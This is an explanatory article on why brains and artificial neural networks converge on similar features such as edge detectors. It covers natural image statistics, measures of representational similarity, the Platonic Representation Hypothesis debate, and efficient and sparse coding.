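# When input statistics alone force humans and neural networks onto the same features

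## Features, receptive fields and the regularities of natural images

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program loosely modelled on one, turns an input such as an image into the activity of many small elements. Each element responds to some property of the input, called a feature. Most modern artificial networks develop their features in training, as they adjust to examples, rather than having them designed by people. An animal's visual system develops its features through evolution, growth and experience. Brains and artificial networks nevertheless often end up with the same features. The best-known example is the edge detector. Cells at the first cortical stage of vision in cats and monkeys respond to short edges at particular angles, and so do many elements in the first layer of an artificial network trained to classify photographs.

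One explanation for why humans and neural networks learn the same features is that natural images have strong statistical regularities, and a system that adapts to them may have few good features to choose from. Other explanations attribute the similarity more to the learner's wiring, its task, or the limits on its resources. The question also matters outside vision. If the input alone determined what a learner represents, a machine that learned from the same world as people would share at least some human concepts without anyone planning it.

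### The same detectors in cats and in computers

The work on animals goes back to the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. According to The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain’s Visual Pathways to Light*, they found partly by luck that a cell fired at the shadow line of a slide in the projector, and that it fired less and less as they turned the line away from the angle they had happened to use.

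Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, from which one can influence the cell's firing. Their method is still the simplest way to understand the concept. They shone small spots of light on a screen in front of the cat and noted the effect of each position. A position was excitatory if light there raised the firing rate, and inhibitory if light there suppressed firing and the cell discharged when the light went off. The term "receptive field" now usually covers both the region and the resulting pattern of input that drives the cell, drawn as a small image.

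Cells in the retina, and in the relay station between eye and cortex, have concentric receptive fields, with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround or the reverse. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of 303 cortical cells as "simple", with excitatory and inhibitory areas lying side by side along straight, parallel boundaries. Such a cell responds best to a bar or an edge that lines up with those boundaries. Turning a bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it, and diffuse light had almost no effect because the excitatory and inhibitory areas cancelled each other. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, describe the receptive fields of simple cells in primate cortex as localized, oriented and bandpass, meaning that each one covers a small connected region, prefers one angle, and responds to detail within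 a limited range of coarseness.

The elements of an artificial network, called units, are much simpler than cells. A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each first-layer unit receives input from only a small patch, and the same set of weights, called a filter, is applied across the whole image. For example, a three-by-three filter with weights of −1, 0 and +1 in every row detects vertical edges. On a uniform patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. If the left and middle columns have brightness 10 and the right column has brightness 90, each row contributes 80 and the sum is 240. If that edge is rotated by 90 degrees, brightness is constant within each row and the sum is 0 again.

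Engineers used to write such filters by hand, but networks now learn them through training. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that, whatever the task, first-layer filters often converge on oriented edge and blob detectors that look like the hand-made ones. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) also describes how many networks trained on natural images learn first-layer colour blobs and filters resembling Gabor functions, which are patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges.

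Finding a receptive field is easier in a network than in a cat, at least in the first layer. There each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights completely describe what drives it. Units that are deeper in a network or that influence one another have to be tested more like neurons, by changing the input and measuring the response. Olshausen and Field mapped the units of their own model with spots and found the same structure as in the weights, but in a somewhat smaller region. For deep layers, researchers can compute how much a unit's output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

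Finding the cause of the resemblance requires separating the ingredients of learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four: architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the learner's fixed structure, including its layers, connections, number of units and any noise in them. The task is expressed through an objective, the quantity that learning raises or lowers, and the learning rule determines how the weights change in response. For example, the image classifier in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. Its data were 1.2 million photographs and its task was to sort them into 1,000 classes, with no explicit requirement to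 detect edges.

A convolutional architecture does favour local features, because each first-layer unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. But edge sensitivity also appears in transformers, which do not process images with small sliding filters in the same way. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) compares the distances between pairs of images inside each layer with the distances that orientation tuning would produce, and finds the clearest edge structure in the early layers. Training can also leave first-layer features poorly formed. In every vision model examined for *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, but those in InceptionV1, an older network, are messy. The guide tentatively attributes this to a weak learning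 signal in the early layers.

### What natural images have in common

Input statistics are the regularities in the distribution of a learner's inputs, leaving aside any labels or rewards. In images, these regularities are strong. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes an experiment in which people guessed missing pixels in pictures with 16 brightness levels. Random pixels would carry 4 bits of information each, but the accuracy of the guesses implied that the pixels in these pictures carried about 1.4.

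Describing an image as a sum of wave-like gratings, from coarse to fine, reveals much of this predictability. A grating's spatial frequency is its number of cycles per degree of visual angle, and its power is its amplitude squared. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) analysed six photographs of scenes in England and Greece, chosen to contain no buildings or roads. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Power therefore fell roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cut the power to about a quarter.

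When power falls as 1/f², every octave, or doubling of frequency, holds the same energy. In the two-dimensional plane of frequencies, the gratings between f and 2f fill a ring whose area grows as f². The fall in power cancels this growth exactly, so the integral of (k/f²)·2πf over the ring is 2πk·ln 2 for any f. Walking towards a scene or away from it moves energy from one octave to another, but the spectrum stays the same if all octaves hold equal energy. Field did not expect every scene to follow this rule, and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions.

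Natural images are scale invariant in more than their power spectrum. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, took 70 pictures in the woods of New Jersey and averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32. The histogram of contrast kept its shape at every block size. They thought this made sense because a scene contains objects at all distances, so no angular size should stand out. The images' power spectrum followed a power law, falling with an exponent of 1.81 over a more than hundredfold range of frequency. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, called scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of such images.

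The power law holds better for the whole collection of images than for its parts. *Occlusion Models for Natural Images* (Lee, Mumford and Huang, 2001) used photographs from around Bristol, divided by hand into types of surface. The exponent was 1.8 for vegetation, 2.3 for buildings and other man-made objects, 1.4 for roads and 1.0 for sky. An animal or a network that saw an unusual mix of scenes would be exposed to a different spectrum.

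Natural images are also roughly invariant to translation, meaning that patches from different parts of the picture have much the same statistics, apart from such things as the tendency of sky to be at the top. Nearby pixels resemble each other more than distant ones do, and this dependence weakens slowly with distance. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured a correlation above 0.5 between points ten pixels apart in standard sets of training photographs.

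### Pairs of pixels are not enough

Correlations and power spectra are second-order statistics, meaning they are computed from averages of products of two pixel values. Correlations and power spectra contain the same information when the image statistics do not depend on position. Higher-order statistics involve products of three or more pixel values, or powers above the second. The distinction between second-order and higher-order statistics matters a good deal for edges.

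Second-order statistics do explain part of what first layers learn. Chowers and Weiss summarised each trained layer by its energy profile, which records how strongly the filters as a group respond to each principal component of the image patches (in practice, to each band of spatial frequency). Networks of one design that started from different random weights had profiles that correlated at 0.97 or more. Profiles from two different designs, VGG and ResNet, correlated at between 0.80 and 0.92, depending on the data. Two experiments count against the idea that the networks had all found the best profile for recognising objects. Deep networks did about as well with the first layer frozen at random values, and networks trained on random labels, which carry no information about objects, arrived at nearly the same profile as networks trained on true labels.

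Chowers and Weiss derived the profile for a simplified linear network. The filters' sensitivity to a component of the training patches is proportional to [1 − (1 − sλ²)ᵗ]/λ, where λ is the component's strength, s is the learning step size and t is the number of steps. The formula does not include the labels. Early in training, the sensitivity is close to stλ, so strong components dominate. After very many steps it approaches 1/λ, which is whitening, a rescaling that removes all linear correlations and makes all variances equal. Real networks stop training between these two stages, and the formula fits them well.

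Second-order statistics can account for which frequencies the first layer favours, but the energy profile does not explain why the individual filters look like edges. Replacing the filters with rotated mixtures of themselves does not change the profile, so a bank of clean edge detectors can have the same profile as a bank of shapeless blends of those detectors.

Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a demonstration that the power spectrum does not capture the edges in natural images. Random noise given the power spectrum of a natural scene looks like cloud, with no edges or contours. Whitening a real photograph removes its correlations but leaves its lines and edges. This is because the gratings that make up an image line up in phase at a sharp edge, and the power spectrum does not contain phase information. Olshausen and Field ran a related test on a picture of squiggly lines. New images synthesised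 to match the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart did not reproduce the lines, but images that matched the joint statistics of blocks of only three by three pixels did.

Kurtosis is a convenient measure of higher-order structure. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power. A Gaussian (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, so excess kurtosis subtracts 3. A positive excess usually indicates heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance would give. Suppose a filter's outputs at ten places in an image are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and −2. Their mean is 0, their average square is 8/10 = 0.8, and their average fourth power is 32/10 = 3.2. The kurtosis is 3.2/0.8² = 5, and the excess kurtosis is 2. If five outputs were 1 and five were −1, the kurtosis would be 1 and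 the excess −2.

Filters applied to natural images behave like the first set. Ruderman and Bialek found that almost any local filter that ignores uniform brightness gives an output with nearly exponential tails, and a two-sided exponential distribution has an excess kurtosis of 3. Lee and colleagues fitted the difference between neighbouring pixels with a curve that has even heavier tails and an excess kurtosis of nearly 9. Field found that filters between half an octave and one and a half octaves wide, close to the tuning of simple cells, concentrated the most energy in the fewest active units. This observation later became the basis of sparse coding.

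Heavy tails can occur without edges. Ruderman and Bialek also found them in a recording of "The Blue Danube", where quiet passages produce many values near zero and loud ones produce the extreme values. Images similarly have regions of low and high contrast, and dividing each filter output by the local variation in contrast made the distribution almost Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of filters. If varying contrast were the only cause of the heavy tails, curves of equal probability for two outputs would be ellipses. In natural images, these curves have corners and straight sides, which correspond to extended edges and to T-shaped junctions where one contour disappears behind a surface.

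### Objects in front of one another

Those junctions suggest that the regularities arise because a scene consists of separate, mostly opaque things, and the nearer ones hide parts of those behind. Lee and colleagues used a "dead leaves" model, named after overlapping fallen leaves, to test how much of the regularity this alone explains. They placed disks at random, each with a random size and a single random shade, until the disks covered the whole image.

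Every position is equally likely, so the statistics are translation invariant. The other regularities depend on the probability P(x) that two points a distance x apart lie on the same object. Points on the same object have the same shade, while points on different objects have independent shades. The covariance between the two points is therefore the overall variance multiplied by P(x), and dependence weakens with distance because distant points are less likely to share an object. The same mixture explains the heavy tails, since two neighbouring points usually lie on one object and differ by exactly 0, but occasionally straddle a boundary and differ by a lot. The ten outputs in the worked example match what eight pairs of neighbours inside objects and two pairs across edges would produce.

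Scale invariance depends on how object sizes are distributed. Lee and colleagues showed that it holds if the number of objects with radius r falls as 1/r³, so that doubling the radius makes objects eight times rarer. Sizes must be limited at both ends, because arbitrarily small objects would cover the image with specks and an arbitrarily large one would nearly always fill it. These limits make the invariance only approximate, as it is in photographs. In 1,000 simulated images, covariance fell off over distances of 2 to 32 pixels almost as it does in real scenes, and the histograms for pairs of filters had the same corners. At longer distances the simulated and real covariances diverge, perhaps because real photographs contain sky. Pitkow (2010), in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, later solved a model of the same family exactly, with textured objects, and obtained the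 joint probabilities of image values at several points.

Researchers still disagree about which part of this picture produces the 1/f² spectrum. Edges alone have such a spectrum, but Simoncelli and Olshausen cite work arguing that the distribution of objects' sizes and distances governs the falloff. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* argues for the role of edges. On a logarithmic plot, the spectrum of a single uniform region is flat at low frequencies and falls with a slope of −3 at high ones. The slope for the whole image is a weighted average over its regions, so many different mixtures of sizes give a slope close to −2. If that is right, the power spectrum reveals little about how large objects are, and the stricter 1/r³ law is needed only for the invariance of the higher-order statistics.

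## What counts as the same feature, and what it means for data to force it

Every learner that sees natural images is exposed to the same regularities, such as the 1/f² spectrum and the heavy tails that edges produce, but these may not determine what the learner represents. An input distribution forces a feature on a class of learners if every learner in the class develops that feature when trained on the distribution. This is a counterfactual claim that the feature would remain if the data stayed the same and the learner changed in any way the class allows.

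A claim that data force a feature has to name the class of learners it covers, because data alone do not select features. A distribution gives the probability of each input but does not rank the properties of inputs. An image has endlessly many properties, such as whether it contains a vertical edge, how bright its top left pixel is, and whether its number of dark pixels is odd or even. An objective, a penalty on activity or some other criterion has to make one property more useful to represent than another. Requiring good performance is not always enough to force a feature. Some networks classify photographs well without learned edge detectors, such as those whose first layer Chowers and Weiss froze at random values. If the class contains only one program with fixed starting weights, every feature is forced, but trivially. The informative claims are about broad classes with a few stated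 restrictions.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give a formal version that allows for chance. They describe a learner by its data distribution, number of training examples, model class, objective and training procedure. Two learners agree reliably if independently trained copies pass a chosen test of sameness with at least a set probability, which was 0.9 in their experiments. Researchers can then change one part of the description, such as the objective, and check whether the learners still agree.

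A feature can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the data. If a network has the feature before training, or develops it no matter which images it is trained on, the feature comes from the architecture. Showing that data force a feature therefore requires a second comparison that changes the data and keeps the learner the same.

### Four reasons for two learners to agree

Two learners can share a feature because they had similar data, the same objective, the same resource limits, or a common origin. Only similar data would support the claim that input statistics force the feature, and in practice these causes usually occur together.

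Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that objectives can limit which representations a network learns. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks at once should have less room to differ. Resource limits, such as a small number of units, noise or a penalty on activity, can also narrow the options by ruling out most codes. But Huh and colleagues point out that having too few units can instead make networks differ more. Two small networks may each miss the best representation in their own way, while two large ones both reach it.

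Cats and monkeys inherited their visual systems from a shared ancestor, so their edge detectors did not arise independently. Artificial networks have a kind of ancestry too, since engineers copy designs and training recipes and often start a new model from the weights of an old one. Huh and colleagues list two related limitations of their evidence. Researchers often aim for human-like systems, and designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Agreement among ten popular models is therefore weaker evidence that the data force a feature than agreement among ten unrelated ones.

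### The same images with different tasks

Giving networks the same images but different labels is a direct way to separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using artificial pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with the three properties varying independently. They trained convolutional networks (AlexNet and ResNet-50) to report either the shape, the texture or the colour. They then froze each network and trained a linear decoder, a single layer of weights, to read all three properties from its upper layers.

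The property that a network had learned to report became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The other two properties became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance (one in seven). Networks trained on different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. So if the class allows any of these three tasks, the images do not force a strong representation of shape in the upper layers, though some shape information survives training on colour.

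In another version, two properties always occurred together, so either one predicted the label perfectly and the data and labels gave no reason to prefer one. Both designs still favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three to decode and texture the hardest. This agreement more likely comes from something the two designs share than from the images. Hermann and Lampinen also found cases in which a network suppressed a more reliable property in favour of a less reliable one that was easier to extract.

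These pictures are far simpler than natural images, and the result concerns upper layers. The first layer can behave differently. Its energy profile hardly changed when Chowers and Weiss randomised the labels, so it passes the test that shape fails in the upper layers.

### From matched units to shared neighbours

Saying that a feature "stays" when the learner changes requires a standard for what counts as the same feature. Under the strictest common standard, each unit in one network should have a partner in the other that responds to the same inputs. A unit-matching score is the average correlation between partners, using the pairing that makes this average highest. If the networks differ in size, soft matching can be used, in which one unit's match can be split among several units.

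Unit matching can miss features that both networks have. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, describe one network with a separate unit for each of three independent features, and another with a unit that adds the three in equal parts. The mixed unit's correlation with each of the pure ones is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Such mixing is common when a network represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on 64 artificial features, starting from different random weights. With 32 units, both networks in a pair represented nearly all 64 features, yet almost no unit had a partner in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to rewrite its activity as a sparse combination of learned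 directions. Matching these directions instead of the units raised the matching score to nearly 1.

A looser standard treats two representations as the same if one is a rotation of the other. A network with *n* units turns each input into a point in *n*-dimensional space, and rotating the space mixes the units while preserving every distance and angle. Procrustes distance is the misfit that remains after rotating one set of points as closely as possible onto the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no rotation, because it correlates the two networks' distances between pairs of inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is ΣKL / √(ΣK² · ΣL²), where K and L are the two networks' centred tables of inner products between inputs, multiplied and squared entry by entry, and each sum covers all entries. None of these measures can distinguish a bank of edge detectors from rotated mixtures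 of them.

Two representations can also count as the same if an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, turns one into the other. This standard is used because the next layer can undo the map. If a network computes its output as W·h from a representation h, then replacing h by V·h and W by W·V⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis compares representations in this way, and so does linear regression, which predicts one network's units from weighted sums of the other's. Some theorems give conditions under which data determine a representation up to such a map.

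Whether the data force anything can depend on which of these standards is used. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums. Without a penalty on the weights, 0 of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances at any finite sample size, because the starting weights determined how each run stretched the space. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. At those sizes, runs under every training procedure also agreed reliably on which quantities a linear readout could obtain from the representation. In this model, the data and the reconstruction objective fix what information is available, but the distances also depend on the training procedure.

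The last standard requires only that each input keep the same nearest neighbours. Take three points A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4), with distances AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5. Squaring the distances gives 9, 16 and 25, which fit three points on a straight line, with A between B and C. The points no longer form a triangle, but each has the same nearest neighbour as before. A linear map, by contrast, can change which points are nearest neighbours. Doubling the first coordinate moves B to (6, 0), and A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. Sharing neighbours is therefore looser than matching up to rotation, but neither stricter nor looser than matching up to a linear map.

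### What a flexible map can hide

A linear map predicts responses from weighted sums of a network's units. If the network has at least as many units as there are images, the map can usually reproduce any list of responses to those images, including random numbers. Researchers therefore fit the map on some images and score it on others. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites evidence that high-dimensional fits can still inflate the apparent similarity between networks and brains.

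Even when tested on new images, a linear map can also hide differences in how strongly two networks represent a feature. Suppose colour accounts for 99% of the variance in one network's activity and shape for 1%, and the proportions are reversed in another. A linear map can make the two networks look identical by giving shape a large weight and colour a small one. This correctly shows that both networks contain the same information, but it is misleading about which features dominate, as in Hermann and Lampinen's networks, where suppressed properties remained partly decodable.

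Model stitching has the same ambiguity. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, then test whether the combination works. Huh and colleagues cite a stitching study in which early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, and another in which a single linear layer connected a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images. Success shows that the second network can use the first one's information once the added layer has translated it, but not that the two networks had arranged that information in the same way.

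### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent debate about these measures began when Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They named this hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by its shadows.

Part of their case was a mathematical argument that fits the definition of forcing well. It covers the class of contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, such a learner makes the inner product of its representations of two observations equal to log[P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. For example, if two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, the log term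 is log(0.05/0.01) = log 5, or about 1.6. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event one-to-one, they would share these probabilities and therefore the inner products. Real pictures and sentences do not meet this condition, and Huh and colleagues themselves asked how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

The rest of the case was empirical, and its main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. To compute it, one lists each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each of two networks, finds the fraction the lists share, and averages over items. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia images and their captions, and checked whether neighbouring images also had neighbouring captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap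 reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### Scores that grow with the size of the network

Gröger and colleagues showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have no similarity to detect. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two networks produce independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, using d₁ and d₂ units on *n* inputs. The squared sample covariances between their units sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average. With 100 units each and 1,001 inputs, that is 10, although the true value is 0. The chance level of CKA therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours counted for each input. With 10 neighbours and 1,024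 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this with null calibration, which estimates the scores that chance alone would produce. They shuffle the pairing between images and captions many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then set a threshold τ at the cutoff for the top 5% of the shuffled scores. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is 0. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

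Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

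### How fine the agreement is

Even when two models pick similar nearest neighbours for an item, they may agree only on broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and need not be very similar to the item. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. In the larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently,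 so each kind has its own *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as one species perceives it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the comparison of local with global measures had mixed up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it linked all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects everything, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also grew with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

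They then also required shared links to agree in length. They weighted each link by exp(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of its two normalised lengths and τ here sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.01, a 1% mismatch cuts a link's weight to about 0.37. Only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remained at that setting, and the trend with capability also weakened as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues described this as convergence of local and global structure, with much weaker convergence of geometry.

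In October, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on neighbours and spanning trees. But agreement on neighbours doesn't generally imply agreement on spanning trees, or vice versa, so a pair of models can pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

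Their re-analysis weakens each of the later claims somewhat. Every spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared between models, so the new global measure mostly repeats a local one. Whether the CKA trend disappears also depends on the calibration method. For one family of language models, calibrating the best score over all layers changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, but at fixed layers the calibrated trend kept its original sign. Whether models converge on global geometry is therefore still an open question.

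Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in large collections at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison, but their measurements suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Making the collection ten times larger cut the typical overlap between vision and language models to roughly a quarter, and that between two vision models to roughly three-fifths. Language models that differed only in their random seed lost almost none of their overlap. The comparison became finer for all these pairs, so the steeper loss between vision and language models points to a real difference in the details.

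Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reported further comparison values in November, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* On the Wikipedia data, the best overlap between a vision and a language model was 0.143, compared with 0.538 between two vision models. With detailed captions written by people, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3, more than CLIP achieved, a model trained specifically to match images with text. Caption quality also affected the relationship between overlap and capability. Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend levelled off for recent language models on reasoning tests, but with the detailed captions Herbst and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models, including recent ones.

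These comparisons of finished models can't show that data forced the agreement, because the models also differ in objective, size and ancestry, as well as in the data itself. Shi and colleagues therefore also built a small artificial world in which two contrastive learners received data from the same distribution but had different objectives. No pair of learners agreed on the exact order of all distances among eight test inputs with up to 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did with 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed after a trillion examples, as the theory predicted, so for these two objectives the distribution forces only the order of the distances. Real vision and language models fit this pattern less neatly. If their distances differed only by a stretch that preserves order, a curve that never decreases should account for the mismatch. Such a curve explained almost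 none of what a straight-line fit had left over.

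## How efficient and sparse coding produce edge detectors

The usual explanation of how image statistics lead to edge detectors is efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural inputs as their limited resources allow. It specifies the objective and limits of a class of learners, and leaves the form of the features to the image statistics. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed an early version, in which sensory relays recode their messages to remove redundancy while losing little information.

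Barlow took his definitions from information theory. A message that arrives with probability P carries −log P units of information, so rare messages carry more than common ones. A channel's capacity is the greatest rate at which it can carry information, and its redundancy is the share of that capacity left unused. A fibre that could carry 10 bits per second but carries only 4 has a redundancy of 0.6. A code that gives each input its own output loses no information, and it can reduce redundancy if its outputs fit into a smaller channel. In Barlow's simplified model, a nerve fibre either fires or stays silent in each short interval, and recoding can change only the average number of impulses. The best code gives the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses.

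Barlow illustrated this with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose that both inputs are usually silent and that B rarely fires without A:

| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 0.80 | Neither fires |
| A and B fire | 0.10 | Y fires |
| A fires alone | 0.09 | X fires |
| B fires alone | 0.01 | X and Y fire |

The inputs average 0.30 impulses per interval, and the outputs average 0.21. Output Y copies input B, and output X fires exactly when inputs A and B differ. A code chosen only for economy can therefore contain a feature that describes a relation between inputs. Edge detectors, which Barlow did not derive, also respond to differences between neighbouring inputs.

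The hypothesis also needs some restriction on the available codes. Two fibres allow 24 one-to-one codes, and three allow 40,320. Barlow assumed that genes, chance and the difficulty of building certain circuits narrow the choice. Most later models narrow it by building codes from weighted sums of either pixels or learned patterns.

### What correlations leave open

The simplest redundancy to remove is correlation between pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes it by finding the direction in which image patches vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The outputs along these directions are uncorrelated.

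When image statistics are the same at every position, the principal components are waves. The covariance c(d) between two pixels then depends only on the displacement d between them. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave cos(kx) gives Σ c(d)·cos(k(x + d)), summed over d. Because c(d) = c(−d), the sine terms cancel and the sum equals cos(kx)·Σ c(d)·cos(kd). The multiplication changes only the wave's height, so the wave is a principal component. It covers the whole patch, apart from small disturbances at the border, so it is not a local feature.

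In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8-by-8 patches from natural scenes. Hardly any resembled a known receptive field in the cortex. The first few looked oriented only because they consisted of a small number of low-frequency waves. Images with the same amplitude spectrum but random phases, which contain no edges, gave components that looked the same.

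Whitening also equalises the variances of the outputs. If C is the covariance matrix of the pixels, a matrix of filters W whitens them whenever WᵀW = C⁻¹. Many matrices satisfy this condition, because rotating the outputs of one whitening matrix gives another. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, so are (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, the correlations leave all 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 angles of the rotation undetermined.

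Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared two of these solutions. One uses the principal components, rescaled to equal variance, and its filters are waves. The other requires W to be symmetric, and each of its filters has a centre one pixel wide with an opposing surround, roughly like the receptive fields of retinal cells. Correlations plus an extra requirement can therefore produce local features, but these have no preferred angle.

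Whitened patches of natural images are not Gaussian, and their heavy tails and other higher-order statistics can single out a rotation. If the patches were Gaussian, their distribution would be the same under every rotation, so no statistic could favour one rotation over another.

### The sparse coding model

Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few items from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They modelled an image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns, I = Σ aᵢφᵢ. The patterns φᵢ, known as basis functions, form a dictionary that stays the same for all images. The coefficients aᵢ, which represent the activity of the units, change from image to image. Learning lowers the cost

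E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term adds up the squared reconstruction error over all pixels. The second penalizes activity, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and all gave similar results.

The penalty has to be lower for concentrated activity than for spread-out activity. Suppose one code uses a single coefficient of 1 and another uses four coefficients of 0.5. Both have an energy, the sum of the squared coefficients, of 1. With λ and σ set to 1, the absolute-value penalty is 1 for the single coefficient and 2 for the four, and the logarithmic penalty is about 0.69 and 0.89. A penalty on the squares would be 1 in both cases, and because rotating the coefficients preserves their sum of squares, it would be the same for every rotation. Olshausen and Field also gave a Bayesian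 reading, in which the penalty expresses a prior belief about how each coefficient is distributed. The absolute value corresponds to a two-sided exponential distribution and the logarithm to a Cauchy distribution, both of which have heavy tails.

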